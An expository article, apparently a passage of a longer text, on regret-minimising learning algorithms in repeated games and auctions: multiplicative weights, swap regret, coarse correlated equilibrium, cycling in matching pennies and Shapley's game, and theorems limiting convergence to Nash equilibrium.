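# Regret minimisation as a model of learning agents, and what it does and does not say about equilibrium

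## What does it mean for a learner to have low regret?

Regret minimisation is a way of making the same kind of decision many times without knowing what will happen next. It also provides a way to judge past decisions. A decision-maker picks from a fixed list of actions in each round, and its regret is the gap between what the best single action would have earned over all the rounds and what the decision-maker earned. The idea goes back to work on repeated play in the 1950s. Computer scientists later built a family of short algorithms around it that need little computation, and firms now use programs of this sort to bid for advertising space.

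*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) starts from a small version of that market. Two advertisers (the users) want the same kind of advertising slot, and each leaves the bidding to a program (its agent). A slot is worth 1 to one user and 0.5 to the other. Each user enters its value into its agent, and the agents then compete in many thousands of auctions, adjusting their bids based on what different bids would have earned so far. The questions are whether the user with the higher value always wins, what that user pays, and whether the bids ever settle down.

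The designers of these agents can vouch only that each agent's regret becomes small over a long run of auctions, so any prediction has to start from there. An economist would normally work out an equilibrium of a single auction and assume that the bidders play it, but nobody has programmed these agents to find an equilibrium.

### Regret over ten rounds

The single auction is the stage game, which consists of the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In repeated play, the players play the same stage game every round, and only what they remember carries over from one round to the next.

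Suppose a learner values an item at 1 and can bid only 0.3 or 0.6 in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Its rival bids 0.2 in some rounds and 0.5 in others. Bidding 0.3 earns the learner 0.7 when the rival bids 0.2 and nothing when the rival bids 0.5, while bidding 0.6 always wins and earns 0.4.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
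| Rival's bid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Learner's bid | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Payoff | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The learner earned 3.7 in total, or 0.37 a round. Bidding 0.3 in every round would have earned 3.5, and bidding 0.6 in every round 4.0. Bidding 0.6 was therefore the best single action, so the learner's regret is 0.40 − 0.37 = 0.03 per round.

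In general, write $u(a,b)$ for the learner's payoff when it plays $a$ and the others play $b$, and $a^i, b^i$ for what they played in round $i$. Over $n$ rounds,

$$\text{Regret}_n = \max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(a,b^i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(a^i,b^i).$$

This quantity is external regret, or just "regret" from here on. It can be negative: if the learner had also bid 0.6 in round 3, it would have earned 4.1, more than either fixed bid would have earned, and its regret would have been −0.01. A learner has low regret when its regret is at or below some small threshold, and a no-regret algorithm drives regret to zero or below as the rounds go on, whatever the others do.

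Regret compares the learner with a single fixed action because an algorithm can match that benchmark. No algorithm can keep up with perfect foresight, which would have earned 5.5 in the ten rounds above. Blum and Mansour give a short proof in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*. Suppose that in each round an adversary assigns a loss of one unit to every action except the one the learner is least likely to pick. With two actions, the learner then loses at least half a unit per round on average, while the ideal sequence of choices loses nothing.

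The formula also holds the rival's bids fixed, although the rival might have bid differently if the learner had bid 0.6 every time. This matters when someone is choosing which agent to send into a market.

### Why following the leader fails

The obvious way to learn is to play whichever action has the best record so far, a rule called follow the leader. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that this rule is optimal when each round's payoffs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Payoffs against opponents who adapt do not meet this condition.

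Suppose action A pays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while action B pays 1, 0, 1, 0. The learner always plays the action with the higher total so far, choosing A when they tie. In round 1 it plays A and earns 0. B now leads, so in round 2 it plays B and again earns 0. The totals are then equal, and the pattern repeats. The learner never earns anything, although always playing either action would have averaged 1/2 per round, so its average regret stays at about 1/2.

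Breaking ties more cleverly does not help if the learner's rule is still deterministic. An adversary who knows the rule can give a payoff of 0 to the action the learner is about to choose and 1 to every other action, so the learner earns nothing. There is some action that the learner chose in at most half of the rounds, and playing it in every round would have earned at least half the maximum total payoff. Low regret against arbitrary opponents therefore requires randomisation.

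### Multiplicative weights

The standard repair is to favour the leader without committing to it. Multiplicative weights gives every action a weight that grows exponentially with its past payoff, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. If payoffs lie between 0 and $h$, and $U_a$ is the total that action $a$ would have earned up to now, the probability of playing $a$ next is

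$$p_a = \frac{(1+\epsilon)^{U_a/h}}{\sum_{c}(1+\epsilon)^{U_c/h}}.$$

The learning rate $\epsilon$ sets how fast the probabilities change. On the alternating sequence above, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two weights are never more than ten per cent apart. The learner earns 0.5 in odd rounds and about 0.476 in even ones, so its regret is about 0.012 instead of 0.5.

The general guarantee has a neat proof. Blum and Mansour give it in terms of losses, with each action losing either 0 or 1 in a round. All $k$ actions start with weight 1, and an action that loses has its weight multiplied by $1-\eta$. Let $F_i$ be the share of total weight sitting on losing actions in round $i$. Since the learner plays in proportion to weight, $F_i$ is also its expected loss, and the total weight shrinks by exactly the factor $1-\eta F_i$. So a learner that loses a lot sees the total weight collapse. But the total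 can never fall below the weight of the best action, which lost only $L_{\min}$ times:

$$(1-\eta)^{L_{\min}} \;\le\; k\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\eta F_i).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging (for $\eta \le 1/2$) bounds the learner's total expected loss by $(1+\eta)L_{\min} + (\ln k)/\eta$. A large $\eta$ inflates the first term and a small one inflates the second. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ balances them, and the excess over the best action is then at most $2\sqrt{n\ln k}$. Per round, and with payoffs between 0 and $h$, Hartline states the result as

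$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}_n]\;\le\;2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}.$$

For an agent with 100 possible bids and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.043 after 10,000 auctions and about 0.0043 after a million. The number of actions has little effect because it enters only through its logarithm. The number of rounds has a large effect, which no algorithm can avoid. If a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions earns a payoff, every algorithm has expected regret of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, because one action will have been luckier than the other.

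All this assumes that the learner finds out after each round what payoff every action would have given, which is often not the case. A bidder who loses a sealed auction, for example, may never learn the winning bid. There are no-regret algorithms for this setting too, which computer scientists call the bandit setting. The learner explores every action occasionally, divides each payoff it receives by the probability with which it chose that action, and enters zero for the actions it did not play. The resulting estimates are right on average, and the learner feeds them to multiplicative weights as if they were real observations. But it needs many more rounds to guarantee the same level of regret. The bound that Hartline quotes for the best-known algorithm of this kind is $2.63\,h\sqrt{(k\ln k)/n}$, where $k$ now appears outside the logarithm as well as inside it. For the agent with 100 bids,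 the bound is roughly 0.56 after 10,000 auctions, which is close to no guarantee at all. These are worst-case figures, and regret may be lower in real markets, but "no-regret" describes the long run, which can take a great many rounds to reach.

### Swap regret

A stricter test looks at the learner's actions one at a time. Swap regret is the most that the learner could have gained by a rule of the form "every time I played $a$, play $b$ instead", chosen in hindsight, with a separate replacement allowed for each action:

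$$\text{SwapRegret}_n=\max_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[u(f(a^i),b^i)-u(a^i,b^i)\big],$$

where $f$ ranges over all ways of assigning a replacement (possibly the same action) to each action. Blum and Mansour use the example of an investor who concludes that every purchase of IBM should have been a purchase of Microsoft. Always playing one action is a special case of such a rule, in which every action has the same replacement, so low swap regret implies low external regret.

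Jafari, Greenwald and colleagues note in *On No-Regret Learning, Fictitious Play, and Nash Equilibrium* that the converse holds when there are only two actions. In the ten-round auction, replacing each bid of 0.3 with 0.6 is the same as bidding 0.6 throughout, so it gains the same 0.3 in total. With three or more actions, the converse can fail.

Low swap regret is harder to achieve, but Blum and Mansour build a learner that has it from $k$ copies of an ordinary no-regret algorithm, one for each action. Each round, every copy gives a probability for each action. A master algorithm then finds probabilities $p_a$ such that picking copy $a$ with probability $p_a$, and drawing an action from the picked copy's proposal, results in each action $a$ being played with probability $p_a$. Copy $a$ receives the round's payoffs multiplied by $p_a$, which ties its regret to the occasions on which the learner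 plays $a$. If no copy has regret above $r$, the learner has swap regret of at most $kr$.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The strategies may be random, but each player randomises independently of the others.

Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, does not require players to choose their actions independently. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) describes it using an umpire who draws a combination of actions from a distribution known to all players and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, once told its action, can expect to gain by switching to another while the others play as told.

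In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) the player has to decide earlier. As Dokka, Moulin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Equilibrium design in an n-player quadratic game*, each player knows the distribution and chooses whether to commit to it before hearing any advice. The only alternative is to refuse and pick an action unaided. A distribution $D$ is a CCE if, for every player and every fixed action $a'$,

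$$\mathbb{E}_{D}[u(a,b)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{D}[u(a',b)].$$

Moulin and Vial introduced the concept in *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978), where they called it a correlation scheme. Its present name came some decades later.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). A CCE in which the players randomise independently is a Nash equilibrium. Hartline uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show that the three kinds of equilibrium can differ. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, as usual, but a tie scores −6 for both players.

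| Distribution of play | Average payoff to each player | Nash | Correlated | Coarse correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player picks at random, independently | −2 | yes | yes | yes |
| The six combinations without a tie, equally often | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| Scissors–paper and paper–scissors only, equally often | 0 | no | no | yes |

In the last row, a player told "paper" knows that the other has scissors and that rock would win, so it would rather play rock. But a player who has to choose one action for every round faces scissors half the time and paper half the time. Rock then averages 0, no better than following the advice, and the other two actions do much worse because of the ties. The distribution therefore passes the coarse test but fails the finer one. Players who produced this record would have external regret of 0 and swap regret of 1 per round.

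### Low regret and equilibrium are the same condition

Now take any record of $n$ rounds and let $D(a,b)$ be the fraction of rounds in which the learner played $a$ and the others played $b$. The learner's average payoff is $\mathbb{E}_D[u(a,b)]$. The average payoff it would have had from always playing $a'$ is $\mathbb{E}_D[u(a',b)]$. Its regret is therefore at most $r$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}[u(a',b)]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[u(a,b)]\;\le\; r\quad\text{for every } a'.$$

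Apart from the slack $r$, this is the inequality that defines a CCE, so the record is an approximate CCE exactly when every player has low regret. Replacing the fixed action $a'$ with a rule $f(a)$ in the same argument shows that the record is an approximate correlated equilibrium exactly when every player has low swap regret.

The argument uses only the record of play and assumes nothing about how the players chose, so it applies equally to people who have never heard of regret and to software built to minimise it. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, observe that the players also need no umpire, because the history of play, which they all see, is itself a coordinating device.

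The result requires every player to have low regret, and it applies only to time-average play, the record of all rounds so far. Current play, which is what the learners do in the latest round, can cycle indefinitely while that record settles.

Researchers still had to prove that players can reach low regret by simple means, without knowing what their opponents will do. The statistician James Hannan did this for external regret in 1957, with a procedure whose long-run average payoff is at least that of any constant action, however the others play. Hart and Mas-Colell credit Foster and Vohra with the seminal result for correlated equilibrium. In Foster and Vohra's version, each player forecasts the other's next action and plays a best response to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that, for example, an action must occur in about 30 per cent of the rounds in which the forecast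 gave it a 30 per cent chance. In the rounds where a player chose $a$, $a$ was a best response to each forecast, and the opponent's actual play matches the average of those forecasts. So $a$ is also a best response to the opponent's actual play in those rounds, as correlated equilibrium requires.

Hart and Mas-Colell designed regret-matching as a procedure that unsophisticated players could plausibly follow, and it requires no forecasting. A player who last played $j$ calculates, for each alternative $k$, how much more it would have earned by playing $k$ every time it had played $j$. It switches to $k$ with probability proportional to that gain, and otherwise plays $j$ again. If everyone plays this way, the empirical frequencies of joint play converge with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria, though not necessarily to any particular member of it. The drawback of this simplicity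 is that a player using the procedure alone is not guaranteed low regret, because opponents who know the procedure could keep that player's regrets positive.

### Payment rules and two questions

For the two bidding agents, then, low regret on both sides means that the record of bids is close to some CCE of the auction. Which distributions qualify depends on the payoffs, and in an auction the payoffs depend on the payment rule, that is, on what the auction charges its winner. Four rules matter most:

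- In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.
- In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.
- In a generalised second-price auction, the kind search engines have used for advertising slots, bidders take the slots in order of their bids and each pays, per click, the next bid below its own.
- In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value that the other bidders get, as measured by their bids.

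Whether low regret is a good basis for prediction depends on two questions. The first, which is empirical, is whether real learners, human or software, have low regret over the number of rounds they actually play. Even if they all do, a game can have many coarse correlated equilibria, with different winners and prices, so the second question is what low regret implies about which one will occur.

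## When do low-regret learners reach a Nash equilibrium?

If every player has low regret, the outcome is guaranteed only to be an approximate CCE, which need not be close to a Nash equilibrium. Predicting a Nash equilibrium therefore requires further assumptions about either the stage game's payoffs or the learners' algorithms. In a few classes of games, assumptions about the payoffs are enough.

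### Games in which low regret is enough

The simplest class is the two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses. Let $u(a,b)$ be what the first player wins, and suppose that after $n$ rounds both players have regret of at most $r$. Write $v$ for the first player's average payoff, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the frequencies with which the two players used their actions. If the first player had always played $a$, it would have averaged $u(a,\bar y)$, so its low regret means that $u(a,\bar y)\le v+r$ for every $a$. The second player averaged $-v$, so its low regret means that $u(\bar x,b)\ge v-r$ for every $b$. Together,

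$$\max_a u(a,\bar y)\;\le\; v+r\;\le\;\min_b u(\bar x,b)+2r.$$

Now suppose the players use $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ independently. The first player gets $u(\bar x,\bar y)$, which is at least $\min_b u(\bar x,b)$, so by the inequality it cannot gain more than $2r$ by deviating alone. The second player loses $u(\bar x,\bar y)$, which is at most $\max_a u(a,\bar y)$, so the same limit applies to it. These two limits make the time-averaged strategies a $2r$-equilibrium. As regret vanishes, the time-averaged strategies approach the set of exact Nash equilibria, which is how the lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023) state the theorem. For agents with 100 actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the multiplicative-weights bound of 0.043 after 10,000 rounds gives a 0.086-equilibrium.

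The proof works because the same number $v$ appears in both players' conditions. In a general game, each player has its own average payoff, so the two inequalities cannot be combined in this way.

Low regret is also enough when each player has a dominant action. Suppose one action pays at least $\delta$ more than any other, whatever the opponents do. A learner who plays something else in a fraction $f$ of the rounds has regret $r \ge f\delta$, so $f\le r/\delta$. In the prisoner's dilemma that Jafari and colleagues simulated, defecting always pays 1 more than cooperating, so a player with regret of 0.05 cooperates in at most 5 per cent of rounds. The argument needs a positive $\delta$. In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is never worse than another bid but is often no better, so $\delta$ is zero and the bound does not limit how often a learner makes other bids.

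Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009) found a wider class, which they call socially concave games. Each player chooses from a continuous range, such as possible quantities to produce. Some weighted sum of everyone's payoffs, with positive weights $\alpha_i$ adding up to 1, must be concave in the joint choice, and each player's payoff must be convex in the choices of the others.

The proof extends the zero-sum argument. Let $\hat x$ be the average of everyone's choices, and let player $i$ consider some fixed choice $x_i'$. By convexity, playing $x_i'$ against the others' average choices pays no more than $x_i'$ would have averaged against their actual choices. Low regret puts that figure within $r_i$ of what player $i$ really earned. By concavity, the weighted sum of what everyone really earned is no more than the weighted sum of payoffs at $\hat x$. So if every player deviates from $\hat x$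 in this way, the weighted sum of their gains is at most $\sum_j\alpha_j r_j$. Let all players but $i$ "deviate" to what they were already doing, and the bound for a single player follows:

$$u_i(x_i',\hat x_{-i})-u_i(\hat x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha_i}\sum_j \alpha_j r_j .$$

With two players, equal weights and regret $r$ each, the right-hand side is $2r$, as in the zero-sum theorem.

Linear Cournot competition belongs to this class. Firms choose quantities, and the price falls linearly as total output rises. Each firm's profit is linear, hence convex, in its rivals' output. Total profit is price times total output, minus costs, and it is concave as long as the price stays above zero and costs are linear. Low-regret firms therefore reach the Cournot equilibrium on average.

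A simpler learning rule can fail to reach equilibrium in the same market. Cournot studied firms that best-respond to their rivals' output in the last period, and *No-regret Learning in Cournot Games* (2019) recounts that his proof of convergence covered only two firms. Suppose there are five firms with no costs, and the price is 1 minus total output. Each firm produces 1/6 in equilibrium. If each instead produces $1/6+d$, each firm's best response is $1/6-2d$, so the error changes sign and doubles every period.

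The designer of a market can sometimes choose whether the game is socially concave. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, model publishers who adjust their documents to rank well in a search engine while staying close to their original content. The engine shows each document with a probability proportional to some decreasing function $g$ of its distance from what the user wants. They prove that $g$ makes every such game socially concave exactly when $g$ is concave. So if $g$ is concave and the publishers have low regret, their documents, averaged over time, approach an equilibrium.

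In congestion games, it helps if each player is small. Drivers choose routes through a network, and the delay on each road rises with its traffic. Monnot and Piliouras (2017), in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, consider the case where no player controls more than a small amount $s$ of traffic. They compare each driver's cost in a CCE with the cost of a fixed plan of picking a route at random, in the proportions that similar drivers use on average. Up to an error of order $s$, the plan's total cost on each road is average traffic times average delay. The actual cost is the average of traffic times delay, which is higher if traffic varies, because delays are longer when more drivers are on the road. But in a CCE the plan cannot be better than what drivers are already doing, so the traffic on each road must be close to its average on nearly every day.

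This result applies to play on most individual days as well as to average play, but the guarantee improves slowly as the player size $s$ shrinks. In a CCE, except with probability of order $s^{1/4}$, at most a fraction of order $s^{1/8}$ of the players could gain more than about $s^{1/8}$ by switching. With a million equal drivers, $s^{1/8}$ is about 0.18, before any constant factors. The theorem also requires delays to rise at a rate between fixed positive limits. There is no such guarantee with a few large players, and low-regret learners in general need not reach a Nash equilibrium.

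### Matching pennies, where only the average settles

The theorems for zero-sum and socially concave games concern time-average play. Current play can behave quite differently, even in the smallest zero-sum game.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both show heads with probability one half. Suppose both players use multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1, so that an action's weight doubles for each unit of payoff. Each player updates on its expected payoffs against the other's current probabilities. The first player starts with a 0.6 probability of heads and the second with 0.5. The table shows the first player at the points where its probability of heads switches between rising and falling.

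| Round | 1 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability of heads | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Average probability so far | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The average probability of heads approaches one half, but the swings around one half grow. When the first player favours heads, the second moves towards tails. The first then follows it towards tails, and the second turns back towards heads. Each player overshoots one half because it keeps moving in the same direction until the other crosses one half.

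The growth of the swings has a short proof. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two players' probabilities of heads, and let $P=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $Q=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ be their log-odds. In these terms multiplicative weights is just

$$P \leftarrow P+\eta(2q-1),\qquad Q\leftarrow Q-\eta(2p-1),$$

with $\eta=\ln 2$ in the example. Consider the product $p(1-p)q(1-q)$, which is largest at the equilibrium. On a graph of $P$ against $Q$, the points with the same value of this product form a closed curve around the equilibrium, and the region inside each curve is convex. The update always moves along the tangent to the current curve. A tangent to a convex region leads out of it, so every round ends on a curve further from the equilibrium. In the example the product falls from 0.060 in round 1 to 0.013 in round 43.

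*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) studies zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, meaning one in which every action has positive probability. It proves that play moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where players nearly stop using some of their actions. This happens even if the players have different learning rates or lower them over time, so the large learning rate in the example is not the cause.

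Smaller steps make the spiral slower, and in the limit of continuous time it closes into a loop. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies this limit for a family of algorithms called follow the regularised leader, which maximise past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. Multiplicative weights is the version with an entropy-based penalty. In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, a certain function of the players' accumulated payoffs stays constant, and almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. For multiplicative weights in matching pennies, the constant quantity is $p(1-p)q(1-q)$.

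Yet these learners have very low regret. In continuous time, a player's regret is at most a constant divided by the time elapsed, whatever the others do. For multiplicative weights with two actions, the constant is $\ln 2$. This bound shrinks much faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the discrete algorithms, so lower regret does not bring current play closer to rest. The discrete algorithm does worse than its continuous limit, though some researchers had expected the two to behave alike, as Cheung (2018) points out in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*.

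In this game, the equilibrium is a good forecast of how often players choose heads over a year, but a poor forecast of what they will do tomorrow.

### Shapley's game, where the average does not settle either

Outside the favourable classes, even the average can keep moving. Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example has three actions for each player (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
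| **T** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose all three actions equally often. But if play starts at T and L, the column player would rather play C. The row player would then rather play M, then the column player R, and so on through the six cells in which somebody wins.

Jafari and colleagues ran a no-regret algorithm on Shapley's game that plays each action with a probability proportional to its regret, if positive. In matching pennies, the swings in the same algorithm's action frequencies had shrunk from 0.02 after 1,000 rounds to 0.0075 after 10,000. In Shapley's game the swings did not shrink, and each cycle was longer than the one before by a growing amount. This happens because a player switches actions only when recent payoffs outweigh its whole record, which takes longer as the record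 grows. The latest phase therefore always makes up a sizeable share of all rounds and keeps shifting the average.

Changing the payoffs in the three 0, 0 cells of Shapley's game to 1/2 for each player turns it into rock-paper-scissors. The players' payoffs then always add up to 1, so the zero-sum theorem applies, and the frequencies converged in the simulations. In Shapley's game, the players have a shared interest in avoiding the 0, 0 cells. Their combined payoff averages 2/3 per round when they play the equilibrium independently, and 1 when they cycle.

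External regret vanishes while play cycles, so the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria without settling on any one of them. Swap regret does not vanish, because the row player would often have done better by playing M whenever it played T. Jafari and colleagues mention the same cycling in a pricing game with more than 50 actions.

A different no-regret algorithm did reach the equilibrium of Shapley's game. It runs multiplicative weights in blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more rounds, with a lower learning rate in each block, and restarts from scratch at the start of each block. Both algorithms have vanishing regret, so knowing only that the players have vanishing regret is not enough to predict whether their frequencies of play will converge.

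### Why no learning rule works in every game

Perhaps a cleverer rule would lead to Nash equilibrium in all games. Three theorems limit this hope, and they rest on quite different assumptions.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies uncoupled rules, in which each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on the payoff functions of others. No-regret algorithms are uncoupled by construction. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that depend only on current strategies. It also requires convergence to be robust, meaning that small displacements from the equilibrium decay exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell give examples of games with a single Nash equilibrium such that no uncoupled rule meeting these conditions converges to equilibrium in all nearby games.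 The theorem does not assume that players are rational or even try to improve their payoffs.

One of their two proofs uses a three-player version of matching pennies, due to James Jordan, in which each player wants to mismatch the next. In equilibrium, all three play heads with probability 1/2. If the third player's payoffs change slightly, the first player's equilibrium probability changes to some other value $y$, while the other two stay at 1/2. An uncoupled rule must leave the first player's strategy unchanged at the new equilibrium, $(y,1/2,1/2)$. But the first player's own payoffs are the same in both games, so the rule must also leave its strategy unchanged at that point in the original game. This holds for every $y$ near 1/2, so the rule does not push the first player back towards 1/2 if it alone drifts away. The same argument applies to each of the other two players.

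The matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so here they add up to zero. Stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

A rule that moved every player straight towards the equilibrium would avoid the problem, but each player would need to know the others' payoffs to follow it. Uncoupled rules, which don't require this knowledge, can reach correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not quite seriously, a conservation law that requires coordination either in the equilibrium concept or in the way players adjust.

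Monnot and Piliouras show how players can supply that coordination while keeping regret low. Their players first try every combination of actions, then tell each other their payoffs in a code made of actions, and then compute an approximate Nash equilibrium and play it. Each player then tests whether the others' frequencies match the equilibrium, and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm for a while when a test fails. Regret stays small against any opponent, and when all players use the protocol they converge to the approximate equilibrium in any finite game. Low regret and Nash equilibrium are therefore compatible in principle, but the early stages take exponentially long, and nobody would expect two bidding programs to develop such a code by themselves.

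The second theorem concerns follow the regularised leader, a family of algorithms that people actually use. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) study the continuous-time version and show that in almost all games, only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. Play that starts near an asymptotically stable equilibrium stays near it and converges to it. In a strict equilibrium, each player has a single best response and therefore does not randomise.

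The proof tracks each action's accumulated payoff, or score, which the algorithm uses to compute its probabilities. A player's scores change at a rate that depends on what the others do and not on its own scores. The diagonal of the Jacobian is therefore again zero, so a set of starting points keeps the same volume as the algorithm runs. If a fully mixed equilibrium were stable, a small set around it would have to shrink to a point, so no fully mixed equilibrium is stable. The argument does not rule out stable pure equilibria, because they correspond to scores in which one action is infinitely far ahead, and a set can move in that direction without losing volume. Equilibria in which only some players randomise, or players randomise over only some of their actions, require a longer proof, but they are also unstable.

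Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria are stable under these algorithms, but when a game has several, stability does not determine which one the learners reach. Jafari and colleagues simulated a coordination game with three strict equilibria, worth 3, 2 and 1 to each player. Play usually settled on the best of them, but in one run the players first favoured it and then, by chance, settled on the one worth 2.

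The third theorem drops the limits on what players know. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, allow any deterministic rule that maps current strategies continuously to later ones, even if it uses everybody's payoffs. They present a three-by-three game in which no such rule has long-run behaviour consisting of exactly the Nash equilibria. Its equilibria form a closed loop in the space of strategies. Some starting points must lead outside the loop, because a continuous flow cannot squeeze a space without a hole onto a loop. A version for approximate equilibria holds for a set of games with positive measure, with approximation errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

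This theorem is weaker than it first looks, because a rule can violate its definition of convergence just by leaving one Nash equilibrium for another. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom worked on the original theorem, stress in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that it relies on this strong definition and on a degenerate game, one whose payoffs contain exact coincidences that almost no game has. The rule "pick one equilibrium and move straight to it" does converge to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point.

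Players must find the equilibrium before they can move to it. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can do this in all games unless the complexity classes P and PPAD are equal. Hartline argues that players are algorithms too, so they cannot reach an equilibrium quickly in every game if no algorithm can. This argument does not rule out a learning rule whose individual steps are easy to compute but which takes exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such rule exists unless P equals PPAD. They prove this for the straight-line rules, because one step of such a rule reveals a line through the equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a known line is easy. They also give reasons why the usual methods of proof are unlikely to settle the general conjecture.

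All three theorems concern deterministic rules that either have no memory or use only accumulated scores. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), however, studied random uncoupled rules in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, and Milionis and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can reach approximate equilibria almost surely.

### Algorithms whose current play converges

A small change to multiplicative weights stops the spiral in zero-sum games. The optimistic version uses the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's, so it counts them twice when setting probabilities. Each player then reacts to where the other is heading and turns earlier. In the matching pennies example, with the same start and learning rate, the turning points become 0.60, 0.43 and 0.54 instead of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.76. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proved that the current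 play of this algorithm converges in zero-sum games.

More recent work has made convergence faster and reduced what the players need to observe. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general conversion for a large family of games. Each player runs an existing algorithm in the background and plays the running average of its outputs, so guarantees about the average become guarantees about current play. In zero-sum games with $d$ actions, where players learn what each action would have earned, the distance from equilibrium after $n$ rounds is of order $(\ln d)/n$. For players who see only their own payoffs, it is about $(d/n)^{1/5}$. This was the best known rate at the time, but reaching an error of 0.1 with 100 actions would still take about ten million rounds, ignoring constants. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$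 Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) obtains a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$ with equally little feedback, for zero-sum games in which players choose from general convex sets.

Other results go beyond zero-sum games. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) covers games of conflict, such as matching pennies, in which, roughly speaking, the players' incentives to change their actions cancel out. In these games, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round, far faster than any of the rates above.

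These guarantees hold when all the players run the prescribed algorithm, so they support a prediction only if we know which algorithm the players are using. The optimistic algorithm is also not an improvement in every game. In *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, Cheung and Piliouras (2020) track sets of nearby starting points under both algorithms. In zero-sum games, the plain algorithm spreads the points out and the optimistic one draws them together, but in coordination games the reverse happens. Auctions are not zero-sum among the bidders, because the seller takes the payments, so the zero-sum results do not settle whether bidding agents reach a Nash equilibrium.

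## What can be predicted from low regret alone?

If an analyst knows only that every bidding agent has low regret, the agents' record of play could be close to any coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of the game. The set of CCEs can be large even in games that look easy to predict, and it can include play that looks mistaken. Some quantities, such as total welfare in a first-price auction, still stay within fixed limits across the set.

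### A mistake that low regret permits

Take a symmetric game in which two players each choose one of three actions. The table shows a player's payoff.

| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **2** | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| **3** | −2 | 0 | 3 |

Action 2's payoff is at least 1 higher than action 3's whatever the other player does, so action 3 is strictly dominated. Without action 3, action 1 always has a higher payoff than action 2. The game is therefore dominance-solvable, meaning that deleting dominated actions one after another leaves a single outcome. That outcome is (1,1), where each player's payoff is 1, and it is the only Nash equilibrium.

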